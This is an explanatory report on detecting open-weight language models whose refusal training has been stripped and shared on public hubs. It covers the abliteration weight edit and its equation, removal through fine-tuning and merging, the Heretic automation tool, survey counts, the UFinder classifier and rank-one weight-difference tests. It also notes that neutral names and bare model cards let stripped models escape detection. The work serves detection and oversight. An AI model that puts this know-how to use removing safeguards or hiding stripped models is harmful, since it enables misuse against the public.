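# Detecting AI models whose safeguards have been removed on public model hubs

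## What does it mean for a model's safeguards to have been removed?

A large language model's weights are the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Most open-weight chat models are trained to decline harmful requests, but a person who can alter the weights can also undo that training. A safety-stripped model is a derivative of an open-weight model in which someone has deliberately removed or greatly weakened the trained refusal of harmful requests. Uploaders usually advertise these derivatives as "uncensored" or "abliterated" and share them on the same websites that carry the official releases.

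Refusal is nearly the only safeguard an open-weight model has. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds: keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs while it runs, and controlling who may use it. Filters and access rules need a server the developer controls. Open-weight models run on the user's own machine, where the developer cannot monitor what anyone asks, as Michigan Public (2026) reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The only safeguards contained in the weights themselves are missing knowledge and trained refusal.

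### What a hub stores

A hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest for language models and held over two million models of all kinds in September 2025, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models on the site. Each upload lives in a repository, which is a folder under the uploader's account name. Most of the folder's data is the model's weights, which are numbers. A small configuration file records the model's architecture, which software needs to assemble the weights into a working model. Chat models also need a template that wraps the user's message in the markers used during training. There is usually also a model card, a page of free text in which the uploader describes the model, the model it derives from and the data that went into it.

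Nothing ensures that a model's card accurately describes its weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found the descriptions of many models incomplete. Smaller files in the repository can also affect behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), which compares two official models with their abliterated counterparts, reports that one of the altered repositories came with an outdated template, which garbled the standing instructions before they reached the model. In the study's initial run, the template rather than the weights could have caused part of any difference in behaviour.

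### How refusal gets into a model

Language models are first trained to predict text, using an enormous body of it. A model with only this training, called a pretrained-only model, continues whatever text it receives and has no habit of refusing, because it hasn't been trained to refuse. Developers then usually add two more stages, which *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes as the most common alignment techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the kind they prefer. These stages mostly change how the model responds to requests, and need not erase what it learned about chemistry or malware in pretraining.

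Until quite recently, it was unclear where the habit sits inside the model, and most of the detection methods depend on the answer. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which is several thousand numbers long in a large model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Layers only add to the list, so what one layer contributes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and researchers had long suspected that particular directions in that space correspond to particular concepts.

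In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal activations (the numbers in the residual stream) over a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones. The resulting vector points from "harmless" towards "harmful". Scaled to length one, it is the refusal direction, *r*.

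A difference between averages could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested both removing and adding it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark. When the researchers erased the component along *r* from the residual stream, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added *r* during 100 harmless requests, models that normally answer such requests began to refuse them. One version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. So *r* has a causal effect on refusal, at least in these models.

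Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that their method for finding *r* is probably not the best one. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be something like "danger" that triggers refusal. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) and the studies that *Minionese* (2026) reviews, found that refusal involves more than one direction.

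### Abliteration as an equation

Erasing a component while the model runs requires special software. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect, and this change is what people now call abliteration. Let *W* be a matrix of weights whose output a layer adds to the residual stream, and let *r* be the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers with length one. The edited matrix is

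W′ = W − r rᵀW

where rᵀ is the same column laid on its side as a row. For any input *z*, the original matrix contributes Wz to the stream. The edited one contributes Wz − r(rᵀWz), which is the same output with its component along *r* taken away. Multiplying the edited matrix by rᵀ confirms it: rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0, because rᵀr = 1. The matrix can no longer write anything along *r*.

A two-dimensional example shows what this means for detection. Let *r* = (0.6, 0.8), and let *W* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then *r*ᵀ*W* = (3, 2), and the edited matrix, *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*), has the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). All four numbers have changed, but subtracting the new matrix from the old one gives the columns (1.8, 2.4) and (1.2, 1.6), which are 3 times *r* and 2 times *r*.

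For a weight matrix of any size, the weight difference, ΔW = W − W′, equals r rᵀW, a column multiplied by a row. Such a matrix is rank-one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector. Someone who has both the suspect model and its reference model (the official release from which it was made) can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for a rank-one difference without prompting the suspect model.

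Ordinary ability tests, however, are poor at detecting the edit. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 79.9 on a standard knowledge test before the edit and 79.8 after it, and its mathematics score fell from 91.2 to 90.8. Arditi and colleagues saw a consistent fall only on TruthfulQA, which asks about misinformation and stereotypes, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss.

The edit's effect on behaviour also depends on factors outside the weights, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, the edit raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance rate (the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing) from 7.0% to 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 model of the same size had a compliance rate of only 22.6% with its default system prompt, but 79.9% without it.

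### Other routes to the same result

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, is an older way to remove safeguards than abliteration. The crudest version uses examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had another model, GPT-4, grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The official Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters received the worst grade on 0.3% of the instructions. After training on 100 harmful examples, it received that grade on 80.0%. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the model had lost its general tendency to refuse rather than memorised particular answers.

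A less obvious method uses no harmful material. The person takes an ordinary collection of requests and replies, deletes every reply that refuses or moralises, and trains the model on the rest. Lin and colleagues call such collections "de-aligned" to distinguish them from "toxic" ones with harmful content. Their example is Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, whose makers trained it on three datasets without such content. The example fits imperfectly because the starting point was a pretrained-only model, which had no refusal behaviour to remove. Filtering the data instead prevented that behaviour from forming, with a similar result.

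Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, most simply by averaging them, and a merge that includes an already stripped model inherits part of its loss of refusal. In the simplest case, by the abliteration equation, mixing a share λ of an intact matrix *W* with a share 1 − λ of its abliterated version gives W − (1 − λ) r rᵀW. An even mix therefore keeps half of the matrix's original output along *r*, and its difference from the official release is half as large but still rank-one. Real merges often involve models with different training histories, so it may be unclear which official release to compare them with. Merging can also produce a badly misaligned model when every parent is safe, as common merging recipes did in work by Hammoud and colleagues that *AlignMerge* (2025) cites.

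Most people who run any of these models run a quantised copy, which stores each weight at lower precision. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 different values, and the model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Quantising repackages a model and does not remove refusal in the way the other routes do, so a quantised copy of a stripped model is stripped too. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) connects 12,360 Hugging Face repositories with the removal of guardrails, and 8,164 of them hold compressed copies. Many use GGUF, a file format designed for consumer hardware. Because rounding changes almost every weight slightly, a quantised copy never matches the official release number for number, even when nobody has touched its refusal.

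### Four things that go by the name "uncensored"

People use "uncensored" for models with quite different histories, so a detector built for one kind may be wrong about the others.

The clearest case is deliberate removal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* examined abliterated versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from the same uploader. Given six sensitive prompts, the official models refused all or nearly all of them, while the altered models refused between 0% and 17%. Six prompts are too few to estimate a refusal rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the altered models have largely stopped refusing.

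Training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama-2 chat model on Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless instructions, the share of test prompts that received maximally harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, compared with 80.0% after training on harmful examples. A company that adapts a model for customer service could publish one with weakened safeguards without knowing it.

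A pretrained-only model was never trained to refuse requests. Lin and colleagues count Mistral-7B-v0.1 among their uncensored models because it has no moderation mechanisms, and its more than 19 million downloads are the most striking figure in their study. But the company Mistral published it in that state, so no safeguards were removed. Comparing it with an official release could not reveal a removal, because it is the official release.

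Other models are uncensored in name only. The literature has few good examples from hubs, since few researchers look for uploads that failed. The closest is an experiment in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), which applied a form of abliteration to several models while they ran and gave each one 50 harmful prompts. Llama 3.3 refused much less often after the edit, while Qwen3 refused as often as before. If someone had uploaded that Qwen3 as "abliterated", the label would have described the method correctly but misled users about the result. The outcome more likely depends on the particular edit or version of the model than on a general resistance in Qwen3, since the uploaded Qwen3 in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* had stopped refusing almost entirely.

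A model counts as "stripped" only if someone deliberately and successfully removed its safeguards, or if it is a quantised copy or merge that carries the effect of that removal. This boundary is blurry partly because intention leaves no trace of its own in a model's weights. A model whose safeguards were badly eroded unintentionally may look the same on any test as one whose safeguards were deliberately but only partly removed. Refusal is also a matter of degree, in both modified and unmodified models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models answered 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, and a handful of unmodified ones answered 19.2%. That study counted nonsense and technical failures as refusals, so it slightly overstates how often the modified models refused.

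### Edited, unrefusing, dangerous

A test that flags a model might be evidence for any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that somebody edited the weights. It is the easiest to establish, since it only requires subtracting the original weights from the new ones, but it is also true of almost every derivative on a hub. Even a rank-one difference does not show what the edit was for. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, points out that a measure of how close the difference is to rank one responds to any sufficiently simple edit and cannot by itself distinguish removing refusal from adding it. It would also flag a model whose developer had strengthened refusal along a single direction.

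The claim that a model has lost its refusal is about its behaviour, or the internal mechanisms that produce it, so the evidence has to come from the model's answers to harmful prompts or from its activations. Even then, the finding is narrow. Hurtado used a separate classifier to decide which of his test models counted as uncensored, and he cautions that such labels certify whether a model refuses, which is different from whether it is harmless. For example, a model may fluently answer a request for a dangerous recipe but get the recipe wrong.

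A model's danger therefore also depends on its hazardous knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the model's compliance rate on dangerous requests by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. For example, a capable model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests scores 0.035. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, its score rises to 0.665. A tiny model that answers 30% correctly would score only 0.285 at the same compliance rate, and most of that would be luck, because each question has four options and guessing gets a quarter of them right. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the researchers found that removing safeguards raised the score more in larger models.

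Separate evidence suggests that a model's safeguards and its hazardous knowledge can change independently. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending two instruction-tuned models in steps back towards their pretrained-only versions. As the blend shifted, scores on a test of toxic output worsened, but accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for the Qwen model. Two models whose safeguards are equally stripped can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they could do, and a detector that looks only for missing refusals cannot measure that difference.

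### How to count a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each model a score and flag the models that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose three stripped models score 9, 7 and 4, and four intact ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags two of the three stripped models, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the four intact models, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 avoids the false positive and still catches the same two stripped models. Lowering it to 3.5 catches all three stripped models, but the detector again flags one intact model.

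For a measure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stripped model scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one. In the example, the stripped model scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

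A test with a high AUROC can still perform poorly on a hub, because intact models far outnumber stripped ones. If 20 of 1,000 uploads are stripped, a test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% correctly flags 18 models and wrongly flags 49, so nearly three in four flagged models are intact.

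## How many such models are there, and can their descriptions identify them?

The number of false alarms a detector raises on a hub depends on how common models with their safeguards removed are there, which nobody knows exactly. Uploaders don't register what they have done to a model, so researchers search Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and sort through the results. Three large surveys using this method arrived at totals of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360. They counted different things over different periods, so the similar totals don't confirm one another.

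### What each survey counted

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used the simplest method, a script that searched repository names, tags and model cards for 18 markers of uncensoring. Some markers, such as "uncensored" and "abliterat" (which catches every form of the word), are hard to misread, but others, including "roleplay", "unlock" and "unsafe", are much looser. The study excluded speech recognisers, image generators and other models that don't produce text, but kept ambiguous cases, which left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts on 9 September 2025. Apart from testing 20 models, it didn't check whether the models that matched had lost their refusal behaviour. A storytelling model with untouched safeguards can match "roleplay", and a safety filter can match "unsafe" because its card uses that word for the prompts it flags.

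Lin and colleagues searched more widely. They found 15,732 models using 15 search terms, including "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd", and another 1,566 using the names of 41 well-known open-weight models. They added 352 from a directory of language models and 160 from web applications that seemed to run on uncensored models. After removing duplicates, they had 17,104 candidates as of 1 July 2025. Their classifier, UFinder, labelled 11,598 of these uncensored, which they define as lacking proper filtering and ethical safeguards. A model can meet that definition even if nobody removed its safeguards.

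*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the only study that both limits its count to models whose safeguards were deliberately removed and separates originals from copies. The company searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. It then used the language model GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidate repositories into categories. This left 12,360 repositories, made up of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. Excluding the datasets, there were 12,182 model repositories, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

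A fourth figure covers only one technique, abliteration. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, by the US broadcaster NPR. NPR doesn't say whether the 6,000 include compressed copies, but they probably do, since that is more than all the originals 10a Labs had found by March.

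| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 9 September 2025 | text-producing models that match a keyword | 8,608 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | early March 2026 | deliberate removals, their copies and merges, and datasets | 12,360 |
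| NPR | May 2026 | models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |

The two totals in the table differ by only 762, even though the 10a Labs data run eight months later than those of Lin and colleagues and production soared in those months. The totals are close because the counting rules differ. 10a Labs excluded models from before January 2024 and models that nobody had altered. Looser rules give larger totals, such as the more than 15,000 claimed for one public catalogue of abliterated models, which includes every repackaged version it finds.

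The closest available figure for how many times someone has removed a model's refusals and published the result is 3,471, though it covers only one hub and a little over two years. The figure of 12,182 is more useful for judging how many repositories a host would have to deal with. Neither is a count of distinct sets of weights, because the surveys count repositories, and one repository can hold the same model at several levels of compression.

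These models are a small part of the hub. A count of 8,608 is about 0.4% of the more than two million models of all kinds. Lin and colleagues put the number of language models at 700,000 in June 2024, and 11,598 would be 1.7% of that, although the hub had grown by the time the 11,598 were counted.

### Growth before and after Heretic

Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face for April 2023 and 872 for March 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows that growth was fastest in the second half of 2024, with waves after major open-weight releases, and slowed in 2025. It links the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models to modify.

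In late 2025 a developer released Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, removing a model's refusals had required working knowledge of its internals, but with Heretic it took a single command. The survey found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, so roughly 44% of all the originals in the survey came after Heretic. The number of accounts that had produced at least one original grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

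Heretic can't account for the whole increase. Its share of new originals in early 2026 was 54%, which leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. That average also hides whatever growth took place within the 22 months. And 10a Labs recognised techniques from metadata, where 21% of the originals gave no hint of how their makers had produced them. If Heretic's users are especially fond of naming the tool, their models are easier to find than other people's, and some of the jump is a jump in visibility. I would be surprised if that explained most of it, 

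since production nearly quadrupled.

The choice of unit affects growth estimates even more than totals. 10a Labs, which also counted copies and merges, found that uploads peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. Compared with the 872 that Lin and colleagues counted for March 2025, this suggests almost no growth. But the monthly number of originals multiplied over that year, so a trend can be measured only by comparing figures from the same survey.

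### Keywords and language models as readers

The accuracy of all these counts depends on the models' descriptions and the method of reading them. The easiest method is to flag every model whose name, tags or card contains a word from a list.

Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on 2,436 models that they had already labelled, half of them uncensored and half censored. It classified 74.18% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Precision is the share of flagged models that really are uncensored, and recall (also called the true positive rate) is the share of uncensored models that the method flags. The paper's figures for keyword matching, 82.60% precision and 74.18% recall, appear to be averages over the censored and uncensored groups. Those averages are possible together only if the method classified nearly all of one group correctly and about half of the other.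 Lin and colleagues don't say which group had more errors, but they had chosen most of the uncensored examples for their "Uncensored" tag, so the errors were probably censored models whose cards contained one of the keywords.

A language model can classify a card by its meaning. It can identify an uncensored model from a card about removing "moralising", or a safety filter from a card that mentions unsafe prompts. When Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct classify the same descriptions, accuracy rose to 85.43%.

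10a Labs used GPT-5 in much the same way, and it rejected 30.3% of the candidates as unrelated to removing safeguards. If the same share held for the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, about 6,000 would be left, though the two studies used different search terms. GPT-5's error rate is unknown. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* lists among its limitations that no human checked the classifications and that 10a Labs measured neither precision nor recall.

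### How UFinder infers what a card leaves out

Reading model cards more carefully doesn't help when a card omits any mention of safeguards. Testing every model is also impractical. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one takes at least ten minutes, so installing 700,000 one after another would take more than 13 years. But they noticed that a card can contain useful information about a model's relatives even when it has none about the model itself. For example, the card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention whether the model has safeguards, but it names the training dataset, which is known for harmful content. A reader can follow that link to guess what the model is like, and UFinder follows such links for thousands of models at once.

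The analysis begins with a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are the 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 datasets connected with them. Each arrow runs from a parent to something made from it. Arrows between models represent merging, compression, plain copying and refinements such as abliteration, while an arrow from a dataset to a model represents training. Datasets can also descend from other datasets, or from a language model that generated them. This information comes from cards and configuration files, so the graph has no arrow from a parent that the uploader conceals.

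UFinder also describes each node in numbers. It takes the text of the card, the parents named there, and the architecture and base model recorded in the configuration file. A separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns this material into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A short code added to the list marks the node as a model or a dataset.

The lists then go into a graph attention network, a neural network that revises each node's list by mixing in the lists of its neighbours. For a node *v*, the new list is

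h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

where hᵤ is the list of a neighbouring node *u*, W is a matrix that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is the weight that *v* gives to that neighbour. The network works out a relevance score for each pair of nodes from their two lists, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

A toy version with one number per node shows the effect. Let 0 mean censored and 1 uncensored, and suppose that a model's own card is uninformative (0.5), its parent model looks uncensored (0.9) and its training data look toxic (1.0). If the relevance scores are 0 for the card, 2 for the parent and 1 for the data, the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The model's revised number is then 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 1.0, or about 0.89, so the model now looks uncensored because of its parent and training data, even though its card was uninformative.

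In the last step, a small classifier turns each model's revised list into a probability of being uncensored, while another sorts the datasets into censored, toxic and de-aligned. Training on the 2,436 labelled models and 171 labelled datasets adjusts W, the scoring rule and the classifiers until the predictions match the known labels. The trained network then classifies all the remaining nodes. Labels spread indirectly from the known examples, in that an uncensored parent raises a model's probability of being uncensored to the extent that such parents usually had uncensored offspring in the labelled data.

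To test UFinder, Lin and colleagues split the labelled examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been tested on. Precision was 98.85% and recall 98.86% for models, compared with 92.50% and 90.62% for datasets.

The comparison with other methods leaves it unclear how much of this success comes from the graph. Label propagation, an older technique that in its standard form passes labels along the links and ignores the text, reached 86.95% accuracy on models. It did about as well as a language model that used only the text, which scored 85.43%. Removing all the datasets from the graph lowered UFinder's score by only half a percentage point. But the published comparison omits an obvious baseline, a classifier trained on the same text and labels without any links. The language model isn't a fair substitute because it wasn't trained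 on the labelled examples.

### What 98.85% measures

The labels behind these figures came from the models' own descriptions. Of the 1,218 uncensored examples, 866 were tagged "Uncensored" and the other 352 came from a directory's collection of uncensored models. For the censored examples, two professionals read the cards of models from companies and non-profit organisations and kept 1,218 that claimed some form of safety training. UFinder's score therefore measures how well it predicts labels from the descriptions they were based on, not how accurately it recognises missing safeguards.

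The two groups also differed unusually sharply. The uncensored models were mostly hobbyists' uploads that advertised their lack of censorship, while the censored ones were official releases with professional cards. A classifier could do very well by learning to recognize a company's card. Ordinary derivatives, such as someone's coding assistant or translation model, are much more common and harder to classify, because they still refuse harmful requests but their cards don't discuss safety. The selection rules allowed few such models into the censored group.

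One of UFinder's supposed mistakes illustrates the problem with the labels. Lin and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged Llama-3.2-1B, which they label as censored, because the model's card warns about unpredictable output. But *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects the safety of public models, treats the repository of that name as the version from before instruction training. The chat model has a separate repository with "Instruct" in its name. In the study's tests with harmful requests, the earlier version scored 17.5 points lower for safety than the chat model, and 34.5 points lower on requests for help with cyberattacks. UFinder's answer was therefore probably closer to the truth than the label, even if the card's warning was a poor reason for it.

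Precision in a balanced test is also a poor guide to precision on a whole hub. If 12,000 of 700,000 models were uncensored and UFinder's error rates stayed the same, it would find nearly all of the 12,000 but also flag about 7,900 others, so only 60% of the flagged models would be uncensored. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying UFinder to candidates that came mostly from keyword searches, where uncensored models are common. They later tried harmful prompts on 84 of the flagged models, and all 84 counted as uncensored. Testing flagged models can expose false alarms, but it can't show how many uncensored models never became candidates.

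Lin and colleagues' broad definition of "uncensored" includes models whose safeguards nobody removed. The most-downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is pretrained only. Four more of the top ten, GPT-J-6B and three sizes of GPT-Neo, are also pretrained-only models, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. Together these five account for about 50 million downloads, or about 28% of the total for all 11,598 models. Another two of the ten are chat models exactly as Mistral published them. For a hub that wants to find models whose safeguards somebody removed, at least these seven are false positives, and download totals that include them greatly exaggerate the demand for stripped models.

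### Stripped models that nobody advertises

All the surveys can miss stripped models with neutral names and empty cards, because such models match no keyword and so don't enter the list of candidates that later steps examine. Lin and colleagues' searches by model name and 10a Labs' search of known producers broaden coverage somewhat, but neither comes close to a random sample of the hub. None of these studies estimates how many stripped models are unadvertised, and there appears to be no published estimate elsewhere.

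Han and Takahashi come closest to the relevant population because they collected derivatives of popular official models, identified by their parent tags, rather than searching for uncensored models. In January 2026, they found 2,688 derivatives of four small models and 3,353 of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the cards that contained common words about training or safety, which left 1,298 for the small models and 2,322 for Llama-3.1-8B, and had a language model check what each card documented. Only 147 of the small-model cards and 324 of the Llama-3.1-8B cards documented any intention or measure related to safety. A card that announces the removal of refusal also counts as documenting an intention, so the great majority of derivatives give no indication either way.

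A missing safety note isn't evidence that a model's safeguards were removed. Most people who fine-tune a model for function calls or competitive programming have no reason to write about refusal. But a few of the models that Han and Takahashi went on to examine show that a card can leave out changes that matter for safety. A derivative of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a dataset of harmful examples, has no safety note on its card, and its name matches none of the 18 markers in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Its average score across safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability was 17.5 points below that of the official chat model. Part of that drop may reflect lost ability rather than lost refusal.

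Descriptions mislead in the other direction too. Han and Takahashi tested a small Llama that its uploader calls abliterated, and its safety score was less than two points below the official model's. Another small Llama, whose card describes training on a content-safety dataset, scored 14 points below the official model. Its maker probably started from the pretrained-only version, because the weights of both differ from the chat model's by the same proportion. The AI models that graded the answers often disagreed, so a two-point gap means little, but a 14-point gap is harder to dismiss. Hurtado labelled models by their answers instead of their cards and counted 57 of 71 as uncensored, but he had assembled his registry largely from public abliterations.

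UFinder could catch some unadvertised models. For example, the card for the Llama trained on harmful examples names its dataset, and UFinder's graph uses such clues. But few cards include them. Only 28% of the small-model cards that Han and Takahashi analyzed with a language model, and 35% of those for Llama-3.1-8B, documented the training data. The hardest case for UFinder is an abliterated model with a bare card. Abliteration needs no fine-tuning dataset, so the model's only visible relative is the official release, and that link makes it look censored. Lin and colleagues describe similar failures, including a model with "uncensored" in its name that UFinder classified as censored because the repository had no description or links.

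Compressed copies are easier to identify. If the uploader names the parent model, and that parent is a known stripped model, the link identifies the copy however little the model card says. Copies make up about two thirds of the model repositories that 10a Labs found, and the company could trace all but 6.3% of its entries to an original model family. Metadata may therefore be enough to identify most repositories descended from a known stripped model, but help much less in finding a new one.

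Comparing the existing surveys wouldn't show how many models they all miss. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, but this method assumes that animals caught in the first sample are no more likely than others to be caught in the second. The surveys break that assumption because they all find models with "uncensored" in their names and all miss models with blank model cards. A large overlap would therefore be weak evidence that the surveys had found most of the models.

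A better approach would be to draw a random sample of derivatives whose cards don't mention safety and test how they respond to harmful requests. At ten minutes each, installing 300 of them would take 50 hours. If none were stripped, the true share would very likely be below 1%. But 1% of 700,000 models would still be 7,000, about twice the number of originals that 10a Labs found by searching for models advertised as stripped.

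## What does comparing the weights with the official release show?

A repository must include the weights for anyone to run the model, so a detector can examine them even if the uploader leaves the model card blank. Subtracting them from the reference model's weights gives the weight difference ΔW. For an ideal abliteration, ΔW is r(rᵀW), a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of the refusal direction r. Real edits rarely match this form exactly, so a detector needs to measure how close the difference comes to rank one. It also needs some way to find out what the edit was for.

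### Measuring how concentrated a difference is

A technique called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a column of length one, the direction in which that piece writes to the residual stream. Each v, also of length one, is the pattern of input to which the piece responds. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the sizes of the pieces. Because the pieces are at right angles to one another, their squared singular values add up to the squared size of the whole matrix, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The rank-one share is the fraction of that total in the largest piece:

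E1 = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A rank-one difference has only one piece, so its E1 is 1. If a difference has k pieces of equal size σ, then E1 = σ²/(kσ²) = 1/k. Two equal pieces give 0.5, and ten give 0.1.

For example, let r = (1, 0) and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then rᵀW = (2, 1), so ΔW has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Its squared size is 4 + 1 = 5, all of it in one piece, so E1 = 1.

If rounding leaves an error of 0.5 in the lower right entry of ΔW, its rows become (2, 1) and (0, 0.5), and its squared size rises to 5.25. The two squared singular values of a two-by-two matrix add up to its squared size and multiply to the square of its determinant, which here is 1. They are therefore the solutions of x² − 5.25x + 1 = 0, about 5.05 and 0.20, so E1 is 5.05/5.25, or about 0.96. The main piece shifts only about six degrees away from r.

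A real model has hundreds of matrices. Hurtado averages the E1 values of two from each layer in the middle third of the model: the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block. A layer writes to the residual stream through these matrices, so abliteration normally changes them.

### What a high value proves

A high E1 proves only that someone made a concentrated edit. An edit that strengthens refusal along r also gives an E1 of 1, though the weight difference has the opposite sign.

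Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce concentrated differences. Many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. At the common rank of 16, the difference has at most 16 pieces, even in a matrix with thousands of rows. E1 therefore can't fall below 1/16, and it is usually much higher because a few pieces make up most of the difference.

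Hurtado demonstrated the problem by removing a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. E1 was 1.0, but a separate classifier judged none of the edited model's answers to harmful prompts unsafe. When he removed the refusal direction itself, 75% of the answers were unsafe. He also trained refusal back into an abliterated model. It then refused every harmful prompt, compared with 12% without that training, but its E1 was still 1.0. If the comparison was with the original release, the remaining abliteration may account for some of that value. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model with an E1 of 1.0 can refuse than that safety training alone produces that value.

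Checking whether the main piece points along r rules out some of these cases. An auditor can find r once for each official release, by running harmful and harmless prompts through the reference model, and then measure the cosine between r and u₁. The cosine is 1 or −1 if the two directions lie on the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a close match is very unlikely to be an accident. The check would clear Hurtado's model whose edit is at right angles to r.

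An alignment check wouldn't distinguish a model with strengthened refusal from one with refusal removed, because both edits change the weights along the line defined by r. Hurtado found that adding an alignment check to E1 didn't make the test more specific, since safety training also changes the weights along the refusal direction. The sign of u₁ doesn't help either, because it is arbitrary, as reversing both u₁ and v₁ leaves their product unchanged.

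To recover the sign, an auditor has to compare what the two matrices write along r. One of Hurtado's alternative measures is built on this quantity:

d = 1 − (rᵀW′ · rᵀW) / (rᵀW · rᵀW)

Here W′ is the candidate's matrix, the dot multiplies two rows entry by entry and adds the results, and negative values of d are set to 0. In the small example, rᵀW is (2, 1). Full abliteration changes it to (0, 0), so d = 1. Averaging the abliterated matrix equally with the official one gives (1, 0.5), so d = 1 − 2.5/5 = 0.5. Doubling the component gives (4, 2), so d = 1 − 10/5 = −1, which is set to 0.

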